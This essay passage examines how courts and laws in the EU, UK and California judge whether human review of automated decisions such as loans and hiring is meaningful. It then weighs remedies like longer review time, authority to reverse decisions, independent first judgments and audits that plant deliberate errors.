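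This comes close to a legal test of real authority, because it depends on what determined the result rather than on the lender's signature. But the court didn't define "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal. A bank that refuses 60% of people with low scores would have a better argument that its officers decide. The judgment remains the leading interpretation of Article 22, although the European Commission proposed rewording the article in November 2025.

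In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic role in dismissing drivers whom its software had flagged for suspected fraud. Uber said that specialist employees reviewed these cases, but the court found that it hadn't shown what the reviewers knew or how they had influenced the result. In a parallel case, the court ordered the ride-hailing company Ola to disclose more about its automated processes, including the scores it used to estimate how likely drivers were to commit fraud. A Dutch court later ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply fully with the ruling against it.

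The Uber ruling seems especially useful because the judges asked for evidence of what the reviewers did, which an officer who spent 27 seconds on a file would struggle to provide.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness or select job candidates are generally high-risk. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

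Article 14 is more detailed than Article 22 about what reviewers need, but it sets no minimum for how many mistakes they must catch. While the Act was still a proposal, a piece in The Parliament Magazine argued that it should require tests of human oversight. Without such tests, a company could provide training, a clear screen and a stop button and still not know whether anyone notices when the system is wrong.

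### The British and Californian tests

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new rules came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that they do not apply retroactively. Under these rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person.

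The new law is more permissive than the old one and lets organisations take most significant decisions by machine, though tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. In return, organisations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a person to intervene. A bank that describes its 180 unread approvals as human decisions is therefore mainly avoiding these safeguards rather than a ban.

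The same Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence" them. The officer's 180 unread files would pass that test, since the officer could have rejected any of them, but they would probably fail the Act's main test.

The Act doesn't define "meaningful", though ministers can make regulations about what counts. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and consulted on it until 29 May, according to Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance*. Under the draft, human involvement must still be active and not tokenistic, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. In one ICO example, an insurer makes an automated decision when it bases a premium on a risk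 score without meaningful human involvement.

Many organisations seem not to realise that they are making solely automated decisions. Chambers reports that the regulator spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many of those automating recruitment were probably relying on such decisions. Thirty employers is a small group, and the conclusion is only probable because it is hard to tell from outside who decided. But ICO (2026) also refers, in the draft impact assessment for its guidance, to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

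California privacy regulations that took effect on 1 January 2026 cover dismissals as well as hiring, pay and lending. Businesses already using automated systems for such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on those systems. The regulations count a person as involved only if that person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. This is the most concrete of these tests, and the officer would fail it on any file they signed without reading.

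None of these laws sets a minimum time per case or a minimum share of overrides. That is probably wise, since an officer who had to override 5% of recommendations could reverse ten files picked at random each day, which would satisfy the rule but harm the applicants.

### Time per case

The most obvious way to restore real authority is to give reviewers enough time. EDPS points out that how much they need depends on the task. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than deciding whether the driver has broken the law. According to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), time was also one of the problems Green raised when he discussed people who review banned Gmail accounts.

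At 20 minutes a file, the bank would need ten officers to examine all 200. It may reasonably decide that this isn't worth the money, and instead have one officer decide 20 files and openly let the software decide the other 180, with the safeguards the law requires for automated decisions. If nine of those 180 applicants asked for a human review, the officer would need three hours for them. That might be a better use of the time than reading files at random, since the applicants may know something the software didn't take into account. But the bank couldn't rely on these requests alone to find mistakes. In the UnitedHealth lawsuit, the families said that only about one patient in 500 appealed.

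### Authority to reverse

A reviewer also needs to be able to change the decision without being punished for it. Allowing this costs little compared with hiring nine more officers, and without it the extra review time is wasted. Even if Poland's advisers had studied each case for an hour, they might still have had to accept the algorithm's answer.

But authority alone does little for someone who doesn't know which decisions are wrong. Aghion and Tirole's uninformed boss can overrule anyone but still has no real authority. The bank should also be careful about encouraging overrides in general, because there is evidence that many make decisions worse and some harm other people. Even an officer with full authority to reverse decisions can have a record that gives them good reason to do so rarely.

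### Independent first judgments

The bank could also have the officer record a decision before seeing the software's. The software then can't influence the officer's first decision, and the officer gets practice. The bank can also better measure the officer's contribution, because it can see where the two decisions differ and, for the loans it makes, which was right.

Ji describes research on designs that try to reduce over-reliance on AI by prompting people to reflect before they accept its recommendations. One of these studies, an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), found that such designs reduced over-reliance, but that people liked the most effective ones least.

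An officer may still defer to the software after seeing its answer, so the bank should record both the first and final decisions. If the officer was right at first on 15 files and changed 12 of them to match a mistaken recommendation, the problem is deference, and more training in credit analysis won't fix it. A first judgment also takes as long as a full examination. The bank could make time for 20 a day, and it should choose those files at random if it wants to generalise from the results to the rest.

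### Audits with planted errors

Waiting for real mistakes is a slow way to test a reviewer when the software makes few of them. An officer who examines 20 files a day, with mistakes in 2%, will come across only about eight mistakes in 20 working days. The bank can test the officer faster by planting wrong recommendations in the files, as described earlier. Airports already do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

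A small audit gives only a rough answer. If the officer catches 15 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from about 51% to 91%. If they catch 60 of 80, the range narrows to about 64% to 84%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones. An officer who notices that the software has approved a loan to a three-year-old may still miss a subtle mistake about a market trader's income. Officers may also resent the test, particularly if the bank uses it to discipline them rather than to find out whether their job is possible.

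The bank can also use planted errors to work out which of the other measures it needs. It could plant some in files that get 27 seconds and others in files that get 20 minutes. If the officer catches few errors in the short reviews and most in the long ones, the bank should give them fewer files. If they miss the errors in both, they probably lack skill or information. If they notice the errors but sign anyway, the bank should find out what they expect would happen to them if they refused.
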